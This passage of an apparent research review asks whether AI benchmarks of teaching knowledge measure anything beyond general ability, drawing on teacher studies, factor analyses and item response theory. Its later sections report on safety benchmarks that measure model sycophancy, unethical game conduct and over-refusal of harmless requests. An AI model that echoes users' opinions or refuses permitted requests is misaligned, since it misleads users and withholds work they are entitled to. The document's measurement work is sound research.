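| Gymnasium | 85 | 0.96 | No |
| Other schools | 113 | 0.61 | Yes |

The same questions therefore measured two separable kinds of knowledge in one group of teachers and almost a single kind in the other. Adjusting for the teachers' own school-leaving grades hardly changed the gap between the two groups' correlations (0.94 against 0.60 after adjustment). Range restriction is unlikely to explain the gap, since the two groups' scores were about equally spread out on five of the six parts of the tests.

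The figure of 0.96 is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people and because the statistical model had to correct for a great deal of error. The raw correlations between parts of one test and parts of the other ranged from 0.11 to 0.55. Gymnasium teachers also averaged 3.5 out of 4 on one set of mathematics questions, so those questions did little to distinguish between them. Still, the difference between the two groups of teachers was statistically significant.

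Krauss and colleagues think that experts' knowledge becomes more integrated, as it does in other fields. Lindl and Hilbert (2023), in *Modelling, structure and development of domain-specific professional knowledge of Latin teachers*, found the opposite pattern when they tested 216 serving and trainee teachers. The serving teachers knew more Latin and more about teaching it, but the two kinds of knowledge correlated less among them than among the trainees. Both results could be right, because Krauss and colleagues compared teachers by depth of university training, while Lindl and Hilbert compared them by career stage. But greater expertise does not always make the two kinds of knowledge more closely correlated.

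Comparing teachers from different training routes gives more direct evidence. Baumert and colleagues compared teachers who had trained in the former East Germany with teachers who had taken the western route for non-academic schools. The two groups scored about the same on mathematics, but the western group scored 0.6 standard deviations higher on knowledge of how to teach it, a gap that differences in mathematical knowledge cannot explain.

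General teaching skill cannot explain good results on the COACTIV tests either. *Secondary mathematics teachers' pedagogical content knowledge and content knowledge* (Krauss, Baumert and Blum, 2008) describes a plan to give the tests to people who should do badly if the tests measure what their names suggest. Baumert and colleagues report that science teachers who had not studied mathematics found both the subject test and the teaching test practically unsolvable. These samples were small, but Shulman's distinction predicts this result.

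COACTIV did not test general pedagogical knowledge, the part of Shulman's scheme closest to many CDPK questions. The international study TEDS-M tested future mathematics teachers on their subject and on how to teach it. Johannes König, Sigrid Blömeke and colleagues added a test of general pedagogical knowledge for Germany, Taiwan and the United States, with questions on topics such as lesson structure, motivation and assessment. Of the tests for human teachers described here, theirs is the closest to the general part of CDPK.

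### Which kind of knowledge helps pupils

If teaching knowledge is a separate construct, it should also predict things that subject knowledge does not. Baumert and colleagues followed 4,353 pupils of 181 COACTIV teachers through tenth grade. They adjusted for school track and for the pupils' earlier mathematics results, reading, reasoning ability and family background. They also rated how demanding the tasks in the teachers' own class tests were, and asked pupils how well their teacher supported them.

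The table gives the strength of each relation as a standardised coefficient, which is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one standard deviation increase in knowledge.

| Outcome | Knowledge of teaching mathematics | Knowledge of mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils' achievement | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Intellectual demand of tasks | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Match between tasks and curriculum | 0.33 | 0.32 |
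| Support for individual pupils | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Classroom management | 0.14 | −0.01 |

Teachers with more of either kind of knowledge tended to set tasks at the right level for the curriculum, but only knowledge of teaching mathematics was associated with more demanding tasks and better support. Its relation to achievement was also large in practical terms. Within a track, classes whose teachers were two standard deviations apart on this knowledge differed by 0.33 standard deviations in mathematics at the end of the year, nearly as much as the average gain over the whole year (0.35).

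These results fall short of showing incremental validity, because Baumert and colleagues fitted a separate model for each kind of knowledge. Neither coefficient for achievement shows what one kind adds when the other is held constant. A rough calculation gives some idea. If we treat the two coefficients as plain correlations with achievement, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two kinds of knowledge, the part left for mathematical knowledge is

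$$\beta = \frac{0.30 - 0.42\,\rho}{1-\rho^2}$$

This coefficient is zero when $\rho$ is 0.30/0.42, or 0.71. It is slightly negative (−0.08) at the overall latent correlation of 0.79, and only 0.07 at the 0.61 found outside the Gymnasium. The same calculation for knowledge of teaching gives 0.49 and 0.38. So mathematical knowledge would probably add little to a prediction that already used knowledge of teaching, while knowledge of teaching would still add a good deal to one that used mathematical knowledge. However, the calculation accounts for school track only crudely, and with 181 teachers the coefficients have wide margins of error. At a correlation of 0.96, as in the Gymnasium, no analysis of this size could show which kind of knowledge was responsible.

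The best-known American result comes from *Effects of teachers' mathematical knowledge on student achievement* (Hill, Rowan and Ball, 2005). Teachers' scores on its test predicted pupils' gains in the two grades studied, even after adjustment for the teachers' certification, coursework and experience. But the test combined ordinary mathematics with the specialised kind used in teaching, so this result also can't show which of them helped.

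### Why countries' scores agree more than pupils' scores

Correlations also depend on whether a study compares individuals or averages. In *The g-Factor of International Cognitive Ability Comparisons* (2007), the psychologist Heiner Rindermann compared results from international school assessments such as PISA and TIMSS. Within these assessments, the correlations between countries' average scores ran from 0.60 to 0.98, and they were generally higher than the correlations between individuals. (Rindermann also used national IQ estimates, which many researchers dispute, but the point needs only the school assessments.)

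Averaging produces this pattern. Some pupils read novels and neglect algebra, and others do the opposite. Suppose these habits typically put a pupil's mathematics score 40 points above or below their reading score. In a country's average over 4,000 pupils, these differences nearly cancel out, leaving about 40/√4000, or 0.6 points. The average still reflects influences on the whole country, such as wealth and the quality of schools, which tend to raise or lower every subject together. Reading and mathematics are still different abilities in each pupil, even if the national averages barely show it.

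The cancelling does not always happen, as the correlations near 0.60 show. A country that puts unusual effort into one subject can still have an uneven profile.

### What carries over to language models

Language models resemble countries more than pupils in this respect. A person chooses a subject and a training route, and can read only a tiny part of what others have written. A large model learns from text by millions of people, including mathematicians, teachers and writers of textbooks on teaching, and rival models learn from much of the same text, so the personal choices that separate the two kinds of knowledge in people largely average out. Models can still have uneven profiles, because developers choose different mixtures of text and some put extra effort into mathematics or programming. But none of the models in the CDPK table had a split anything like the one between Germany's training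 routes.

If models can be compared with teachers, COACTIV similarly suggests that the two kinds of knowledge will be hard to tell apart in models' scores. Nearly all large models have been trained on a great deal of both mathematics and advice on teaching it, which makes them more like the Gymnasium teachers than like teachers in other schools. Models lack classroom experience, but this may matter less than one would think. Krauss and colleagues note that COACTIV found no positive correlation between years of teaching and either kind of knowledge. Teachers seem to acquire most of what these tests measure during teacher training, and much of that is probably available in writing.

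Models may also answer the same questions differently from teachers. An experienced teacher might recognise the useful list of decimals from having seen pupils ignore the decimal point. A model that reasons well could instead work through each list and find the one where this mistake changes the order. For that model, a question about pupils' errors would be partly a test of mathematics. Hill and colleagues say that teachers, too, can solve another of their questions, on errors in column addition, either from knowledge of typical mistakes or by careful mathematical analysis.

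The human evidence therefore makes it plausible that teaching knowledge is separate from subject knowledge, but it doesn't predict that the difference will show up in models' scores. Models train on much of the same text, which makes a difference less likely to show up even if the two kinds of knowledge are separate. If models with similar mathematics scores still differed reliably in their knowledge of how to teach mathematics, that would be strong evidence that the two are separate. A correlation near 1 between the two sets of scores would be only weak evidence that they measure the same knowledge.

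## How closely AI benchmark scores move together

AI benchmark scores tend to correlate closely even when the benchmarks cover different subjects, which makes the correlation of 0.94 between CDPK and SEND less striking. MMLU is the best comparison because its questions, like CDPK's, have four options and a one-letter answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, used 4,272 models' answers to 13,232 MMLU questions in 56 subjects to correlate the models' scores for every pair of subjects. The median correlation was 0.916. MMLU's subjects range from nutrition and marketing to world history, so most pairs have little content in common.

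CDPK and SEND therefore correlate only slightly more than a typical pair of MMLU subjects. Even that small difference could come from chance error, which lowers correlations more on shorter tests, and the median MMLU subject in this study has 173 questions, fewer than either teaching benchmark. The comparison is also rough because it uses two different samples of models. Still, a correlation of 0.94 is little evidence that both benchmarks measure knowledge of teaching in particular.

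Benchmarks with different formats agree less. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills by rank correlation, which uses only each model's position in the ranking and ignores the size of the gaps. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a mathematics benchmark agrees with a coding benchmark nearly as well as with another mathematics benchmark. (Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. It also swaps the two medians in its description of the method, but the order given here is the one that fits its conclusion.)

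Some pairs of benchmarks in this comparison have only five models in common. By Fisher's method, a correlation of 0.73 from five models has a confidence interval of about −0.45 to 0.98, so only the median correlation is informative. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks agree more when they cover models from many years, because almost any test ranks a model from 2019 below one from 2025.

### From many correlations to one dimension

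Fifty-six subjects make 1,540 pairs, too many to read one by one, so researchers usually condense the correlations with principal component analysis or factor analysis. Suppose many models are tested on teaching, history and programming, and that teaching and history scores correlate at 0.8, while programming correlates with each of them at 0.5.

Principal component analysis puts the three sets of scores on a common scale and finds the weighted sum that varies most from model to model, called the first component. Here the weights are 0.61 for both teaching and history and 0.50 for programming, and the first component accounts for 74% of the variance in the three tests. The second component, the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variance, accounts for another 20% and mainly contrasts programming with the other two tests.

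Factor analysis assumes that each score combines a part that comes from a factor the tests share with a part specific to that test, which includes chance error. A single factor reproduces all three correlations if its own correlations with the tests, called loadings, are 0.89 for teaching, 0.89 for history and 0.56 for programming, because 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8 and 0.89 × 0.56 is about 0.5. Squaring each loading gives the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 80% for teaching, 80% for history and 31% for programming, or 64% on average.

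The same scores therefore yield 74% by one method and 64% by the other. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that component analysis does not model error, so quirks such as the wording of one benchmark's instructions end up in the components. The example also shows that a single factor can explain every correlation and still leave most of the variance in a benchmark's scores unexplained, in this case 69% for programming.

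The number of tests affects the percentages too. If $k$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

If every pair of tests correlates at $r = 0.5$, the first component explains 67% of the variance with three tests, 60% with five and 51% with forty. The first component can therefore explain a larger share of the variance in a study of five benchmarks than in a study of forty, even if the benchmarks are equally correlated in both.

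### One large dimension and a small, unstable second one

Two early studies found different numbers of factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) report in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one dominant factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put that factor's share of the variance at 85%, while Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts it at 66%. The 66% may be a share of all the variance, and the 85% a share of only the variance that the factors explain. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor "general achievement" because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve new problems.

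More recent studies also find one dominant dimension. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a factor analysis on the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than those found in random data of the same size. Only one factor met this test. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

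The first component explains a smaller share of the variance in a more varied set of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a component analysis of the data behind its capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. Many models had no score on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar entries in the table. These estimates may make the data look more uniform than they are.

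The second component was only borderline significant under parallel analysis. Its weights were positive for tasks in which a model operates a computer or works through a long job, and negative for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". In this table, the clearest difference between models beyond general ability was related more to who built them than to any one field of knowledge.

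Zeng and Papailiopoulos studied a larger and newer table of public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks as of May 2026. Only 23% of its cells are filled. They hid some of the known scores, predicted them from the rest using different numbers of dimensions, and got the smallest errors with two. They also checked smaller tables with no missing scores. For 42 models on four benchmarks, the first dimension accounted for 90% of the variance and the first two for 98%. For 11 models on seven benchmarks, the figures were 78% and 91%.

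All 133 benchmarks had weights of the same sign on the first dimension. The second dimension separated tests of coding and long documents from tests of competition mathematics and web research. Four of the five models at the coding end were again versions of Claude, but the benchmarks were split differently than in Epoch AI's analysis. Tasks that require a model to act on its own were at Claude's end in Epoch AI's analysis, while the web research tasks were at the opposite end here. The first dimension looks much the same in every study, but the second depends heavily on which models and tests are included.

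Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict a hidden score with a median error of 4.6 points using two dimensions. If CDPK were as predictable as their benchmarks, a school could tell a strong model from a weak one without running CDPK. But the scores in the middle third of the CDPK table are within about seven points of one another, so predictions with errors of this size would often put those models in the wrong order. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also stress that a benchmark with a predictable score can still be worth running, for example to find out where a model fails.

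### Is the general dimension shrinking?

Krakauer argues that the first component peaked around 2023 and has since weakened as models specialised. The data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, although only 19 of them have scores on all five of the main benchmarks. For those 19, the first component accounts for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then used four benchmarks, on general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval), and analysed each period separately:

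| Period | Models | Share of the first component | Smallest share possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 50% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 25% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 25% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 33% |

The last column follows from arithmetic. Three models can differ along at most two dimensions, so the larger of the two must account for at least half the variance, whatever the scores are.

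The drop in the first component's share from 92% to 64% coincides with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. But the latest period has only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor. Range restriction could also explain the drop, since the later models are all strong. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a growing sample, the share never fell below 90% and ended at 93%.

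Krakauer's other evidence of specialisation is that, once the first component is removed, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer concludes that general ability hides specialised abilities that trade off against one another, but the method produces an average close to this even without such trade-offs. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so a model's leftover scores must add up to nearly zero, and a model that does better than expected on one benchmark has to do worse than expected on others. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to about −1/4. A test of CDPK by this method should therefore leave CDPK out of the measure of general ability.

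The individual pairs are more informative than the average. The leftover scores on MATH and GPQA correlate at 0.59, and those on GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. This suggests that difficult reasoning varies somewhat separately from routine calculation and coding, though the evidence comes from only 19 models.

### Subjects with an order of their own

The MMLU data include far more questions and models, so they can show more precisely which subjects depart from the general pattern. Xie and colleagues estimated each model's ability in each subject from its answers to individual questions, accounting for how hard each question was and how well it separated strong models from weak ones. They also estimated a general ability, defined as the one closest on average to all 56 subject abilities. The table shows how closely the models' ranking in some of the subjects matches their ranking in general ability.

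| Subject | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Professional psychology | 1.00 |
| High school psychology | 1.00 |
| Nutrition | 1.00 |
| Sociology | 0.98 |
| High school physics | 0.91 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.90 |
| High school mathematics | 0.89 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.85 |
| Machine learning | 0.85 |
| Global facts | 0.70 |
| College mathematics | 0.44 |

For most subjects the match is nearly perfect, and most of those that keep an order of their own are mathematical. MMLU has no subject on education. The closest are probably the two in psychology, and they rank models exactly as general ability does. If CDPK behaves in the same way, its scores will add very little to a score on MMLU as a whole. (The method pulls each subject towards general ability unless the answers clearly justify a difference, so the perfect figures are slightly too good.)

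Mathematics tests rank models differently from tests in other subjects, and CDPK's questions on teaching mathematics might partly reproduce that ranking. If so, CDPK could rank models differently from MMLU for a reason unrelated to teaching.

Poor questions may explain some of the departures. For about a fifth of the questions, Xie and colleagues found no positive relation between a model's ability and its chance of answering correctly. On average, the models got only 17% of these questions right, worse than guessing. Such questions were especially common in abstract algebra, high school mathematics and several other subjects. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why moral scenarios ranks the models differently, because it has 895 questions, the second most of any subject.

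The sample is also less varied than one might expect from its size, because about 98% of the 4,272 models are community variants of a fairly small number of base models. Many of the highest-ranked models belong to one series whose results other users of the leaderboard had questioned. The leaderboard has since been archived, so the study provides little evidence about the newest models.

### How much size and release date explain

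Larger models tend to do better on everything, which alone would make benchmarks correlate. Kearns tested how much of the correlation model size explains, using 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection chosen because earlier models did worse on it than people. The mean rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It reached 0.93 for two tasks that both involve looking up the attributes of listed objects, and fell to 0.11 between a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars.

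Kearns then predicted each model's score on each task from its number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training, and correlated the parts of the scores that this didn't predict. The mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but three-quarters of the average correlation remains. Size accounted for 52% of the variance in scores on a task about humorous edits to names, but 12% on the puzzle about liars.

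Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was mostly a stand-in for size. The results support this only in part. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But this model also rescales the scores, stretching differences near the guessing rate and near 100%. When Kearns used the new scale without including size, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the change of scale, rather than the inclusion of size, broke up the dominant factor. The number of things that benchmarks appear to measure therefore depends partly on how their scores are scaled.

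Release date has a similar effect to size, because newer models have better training methods and usually more training text. Krakauer predicted scores on five benchmarks from release date alone, which accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, all ten correlations between the benchmarks were still positive and averaged 0.71. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

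Neither study controlled for model size and release date together, and size and date are incomplete measures of a model's training. Two models of the same size, released in the same month, can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text. Controlling for these differences would probably lower the remaining correlations further, but developers of the leading models rarely publish the necessary details.

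### Why the rest of the agreement exists

Psychologists have argued over the same question in people for more than a century. Krakauer separates the fact that test scores correlate from the claim that a single ability causes the correlation. Spearman made that claim and compared the ability to a mental energy that people bring to every task.

Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that test scores would correlate even without a general ability, as long as each test draws on many small skills and the tests share some of them. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each test uses 60 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. The first principal component of ten such tests would explain 64% of the variance, even though the example includes no general ability.

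A more recent theory, mutualism, holds that separate abilities strengthen one another as they develop. A child who reads well learns more history, and knowing history makes further reading easier. This too makes scores correlate without a common cause. All three theories predict positive correlations and a large first component, so component analysis cannot distinguish between them.

Each theory could plausibly apply to language models. One underlying ability, such as skill at drawing inferences from text, might drive performance on every test. Or the tests might overlap in Thomson's sense, since a question about teaching and one about law both require a model to read carefully and reject wrong options. Mutualism would apply if learning to program also made a model better at logic. Two other explanations have no close equivalent in people. Rival models share training text, and companies want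 products that do everything, so they may work on many unrelated abilities at once.

Epoch AI describes this last possibility as a "contingent" world, in which every gain on every benchmark requires separate work. In the opposite, "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though such data might also improve performance on other tasks.

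Epoch AI suggests telling the two worlds apart by giving models an unusual test they had not trained for and checking whether general ability predicts the results. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to doing this with three tests adapted from clinical psychology: completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating a search, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which fits a deep world.

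One exception was the new test's pattern puzzles when models saw them as images. Scores on these correlated at only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks, but at 0.87 with another set of abstract puzzles, though only six models had taken both. With ten models, the 0.86 correlation for the combined score has a range of about 0.5 to 0.97, and the figure for the image puzzles is even less certain. Still, the result illustrates how a total score can follow general ability while one part of the test measures something else. Similarly, a small group of CDPK questions might depend on teaching knowledge but have little effect on the total.

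### Where the teaching benchmarks fit

Developers are unlikely to have trained their models for CDPK, because Lelièvre and colleagues had not released its questions before their paper, and the original exams were online only in Spanish, without the answers attached. Even so, the best CDPK score available for ten US cents per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) rose from 50% in April 2024 to 70% that November and 82% by June 2025.

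This rise seems more likely to have come from general ability, broader training text or practice on exam questions of all kinds than from specific work on teaching knowledge. Google's LearnLM, the model built for education, did not stand out, and models from many other companies improved as well. None of these general causes would give CDPK scores much of a pattern of their own.

Size can't be the main reason that CDPK and SEND agree. Seven of the models in the published results have seven or eight billion parameters according to their names, and their scores still differ widely:

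| Model | CDPK (%) | SEND (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 73.5 | 69.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| LFM-7B | 61.9 | 58.6 |
| Gemini-1.5 Flash 8B | 59.2 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.4 | 60.0 |
| Command R7B | 46.1 | 53.2 |

The two benchmarks correlate at 0.85 across these seven models. Most of that correlation comes from the first and last models in the table. Among the other five, the two scores are almost unrelated (0.13), much as they are in the middle third of the full list.

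The result is the same in a larger group of 23 models that have a single parameter count in their names and scores on both benchmarks. This group leaves out models that use only part of their parameters at a time, because their effective size is unclear. CDPK and SEND again correlate at 0.94. Controlling for the logarithm of size lowers the correlation to 0.85, or to 0.82 without the very weak Llama-3.2 1B. So models that do better on CDPK than expected for their size usually do better on SEND as well. They may know more about teaching, or they may simply be newer models with better training, like Qwen-3 8B.

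Telling these possibilities apart requires scores on a general benchmark for the same models, preferably all from one source. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than five points. Mixing sources would add this kind of error and lower the correlation with CDPK, making CDPK look more distinctive than it is.

The MMLU results allow a rough guess at how strongly CDPK and SEND would correlate after controlling for average performance on MMLU subjects. If every pair of subjects correlated at the median of 0.916, each subject would correlate with the average of the others at about 0.956. Suppose both teaching benchmarks also correlated with the MMLU average at 0.956. Given the 0.94 correlation between them, their partial correlation would then be 0.30. The margin of error on the 0.94 alone gives a range from about zero to 0.5. The calculation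 also combines two different samples of models, so it is only an illustration. But if the true partial correlation is near 0.3, it would take roughly 45 independent models to distinguish it from zero, and the 97 models in the CDPK study may provide only as much information as about 20 independent ones.

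## Whether benchmarks of different abilities can be told apart

If a benchmark's content affects its scores, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a benchmark of factual knowledge. Epoch AI found only a small difference between the two kinds of pairs, and some pairs had very few models in common. A better test would score the same models on every benchmark and label each benchmark with the ability it is supposed to measure.

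### Safety benchmarks that follow general ability

AI safety researchers faced this problem early because they wanted to know whether models were becoming safer or only more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored 26 chat models on general capability, using the first principal component of the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means better behaviour.

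| Benchmark | Intended use | Rank correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Testing knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Testing whether models repeat common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Studying how to supervise expert-level models | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Testing for discrimination in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Testing for ethical conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
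| Sycophancy | Testing whether models echo the user's opinions | −0.67 |

The 12 capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A thirteenth benchmark of the same kind would correlate with the combined score of those 12 at about 0.81, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA behaved like extra capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks closely followed general capability, so a developer could present a larger model as safer without having done any work on safety.

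ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise bad conduct, while MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy measure what it does. Ren and colleagues suggest that benchmarks of moral knowledge may follow general ability more than benchmarks of behaviour do, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation each time. The questions in CDPK are about what a teacher should do, so it is closer to ETHICS.

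The scoring formula can matter as much as the questions. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues measured calibration on MMLU in two ways. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, and calibration error at only 0.20. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time has a calibration error of zero, and so does a model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But the Brier score also includes a term $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. This term is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets the better Brier score.

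### Rankings within and between concepts

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with a concept, based on existing categories or its creators' description. Seventeen benchmarks had capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarisation), and 39 had safety labels such as refusal or bias.

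The team dropped eight benchmarks, four because the best model scored barely higher than the median one, and four because the scores depended too much on the form of the answer. For example, bAbI's instructions asked for a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

Desai and colleagues correlated the model rankings from every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. They then compared the average correlation for pairs that shared a concept with the average for pairs that did not. Among the capability benchmarks, leaving out summarisation, the two averages were within 0.01 of each other. So a reasoning benchmark agreed with a knowledge benchmark about as well as capability benchmarks that shared a concept agreed with each other. The result was the same for models released before October 2024 and for newer ones.

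Summarisation did separate from the other capabilities. But its two benchmarks were the only ones scored by counting the word pairs that a summary shares with a reference text, so the scoring may explain the difference.

Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less than capability benchmarks did, by 0.29 on average. A label such as "bias" may cover several things, but unreliable measures also produce low correlations. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, scored seven models on six qualities of reasoning and found that logical coherence from step to step had no significant correlation with accuracy or any other quality. Coherence could be a separate ability, but a program judged it, and an earlier study they cite found only moderate agreement between such judgements and people's.

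### One trait or two

Total scores hide which questions each model got right. Desai and colleagues therefore also analysed individual answers, using item response theory, a family of statistical models for the chance that a given test-taker answers a given question correctly. In its simplest form, each model $m$ has one number $\theta_m$, called its trait, and each question $i$ has a difficulty $b_i$:

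$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

A language model whose trait equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if the trait is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) lists three assumptions behind statistical models of this kind: a higher trait raises the chance of success on every question, a single trait underlies all the answers, and answers to different questions are independent once the trait is known.

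Desai and colleagues took two benchmarks at a time and fitted this formula in two ways. The shared version gave each model one trait for both benchmarks, and the separate version gave it one trait per benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers during fitting and checked how well each version predicted them. This keeps the comparison fair, since the separate version's extra traits improve its predictions only if they capture a real pattern.

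The test can detect when models have opposite strengths. Suppose all the questions are equally hard, and model A gets 73% right on teaching and 27% on tax law, while model B does the reverse. The separate version gives A a trait of 1 for teaching and −1 for tax law, and predicts both results. The shared version has to use one trait per model for both subjects. That trait is 0 for both models, so it predicts a 50% chance that each answer is correct.

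Desai and colleagues scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the example, the AUC is 0.73 for the separate version and 0.50 for the shared one, a gain of 0.23. If A had beaten B by the same margin on both subjects, the gain would be zero.

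Gains on real benchmarks are much smaller, partly because questions differ in difficulty and both versions can predict many answers from difficulty alone.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Both on knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both on reasoning | 0.016 |
| One on knowledge, one on reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both on refusal | 0.021 |
| Both on over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

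Separate traits helped less for a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark (0.011) than for two reasoning benchmarks (0.016). Desai and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning do not measure distinguishable concepts.

However, the knowledge benchmarks did resemble one another more than they resembled the reasoning benchmarks. An alternative explanation is that knowledge is a fairly coherent category, unlike reasoning, which here covers school arithmetic, law-school logic puzzles, legal arguments and matching database records. One of the benchmarks, MATH, had only 30 questions, so its results contain a lot of chance error. Format may also matter, because all four knowledge benchmarks in this analysis were multiple-choice, while half of the eight reasoning benchmarks needed a written answer.

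Desai and colleagues also limited replies on multiple-choice benchmarks to five tokens, so most models could not write out their working for a logic puzzle. Reasoning tested this way may look more like recall. Extended reasoning helped the Qwen models with only some kinds of teaching question, so knowledge and reasoning benchmarks might be easier to tell apart if models could reason at length.

For specialised tests, the most informative figure is the 0.002 for the four knowledge benchmarks, which include MMLU and MedQA, a set of questions from medical board exams. It means that, on average, a single trait predicted answers to a pair of these benchmarks almost as well as separate traits did. Desai and colleagues count this as agreement within a concept because both benchmarks in a pair are labelled "knowledge". Someone who regards medical knowledge as a separate construct would count it as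 a failure to distinguish medical knowledge from other knowledge.

The simplest form of item response theory also assumes that every question distinguishes equally well between strong and weak models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted a fuller version to answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. The assumption failed on all eight, and some questions distinguished models about ten times as sharply as others in the same benchmark.

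This flaw probably makes benchmarks look more separate than they are. If one benchmark spreads the models out less than another, the separate version can shrink the differences between the models' traits on that benchmark. It can then predict better even when both benchmarks rank the models identically. The flaw is therefore unlikely to explain why knowledge and reasoning could not be told apart.

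The problem with the fuller version is that it must estimate more numbers from few models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, caution that AI benchmarks often depart from the conditions of human testing, for which the standard methods were developed. To check this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used half of their models to find the 25 questions that best distinguished between models on one benchmark. In the other half, these questions kept only 28% of their estimated power to distinguish between models. Adding statistical constraints raised this to 68%.

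### Refusal and over-refusal

A refusal benchmark rewards a model for declining harmful requests. An over-refusal benchmark rewards it for answering harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program. Treating refusal and over-refusal as separate traits gave a gain of 0.062, the largest for any two concepts. Models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42.

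Desai and colleagues regard this as a success, because researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to measure a fault that refusal benchmarks don't detect. But the result could also arise if models differed only in caution, with cautious models declining harmful and harmless requests alike. One number would then describe each model completely. The shared version would still predict badly, because in it a higher trait improves results on both benchmarks, whereas more caution improves refusal results and worsens over-refusal results. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores on privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks to avoid this problem in comparisons with capability benchmarks, but they do not mention doing so for refusal and over-refusal.

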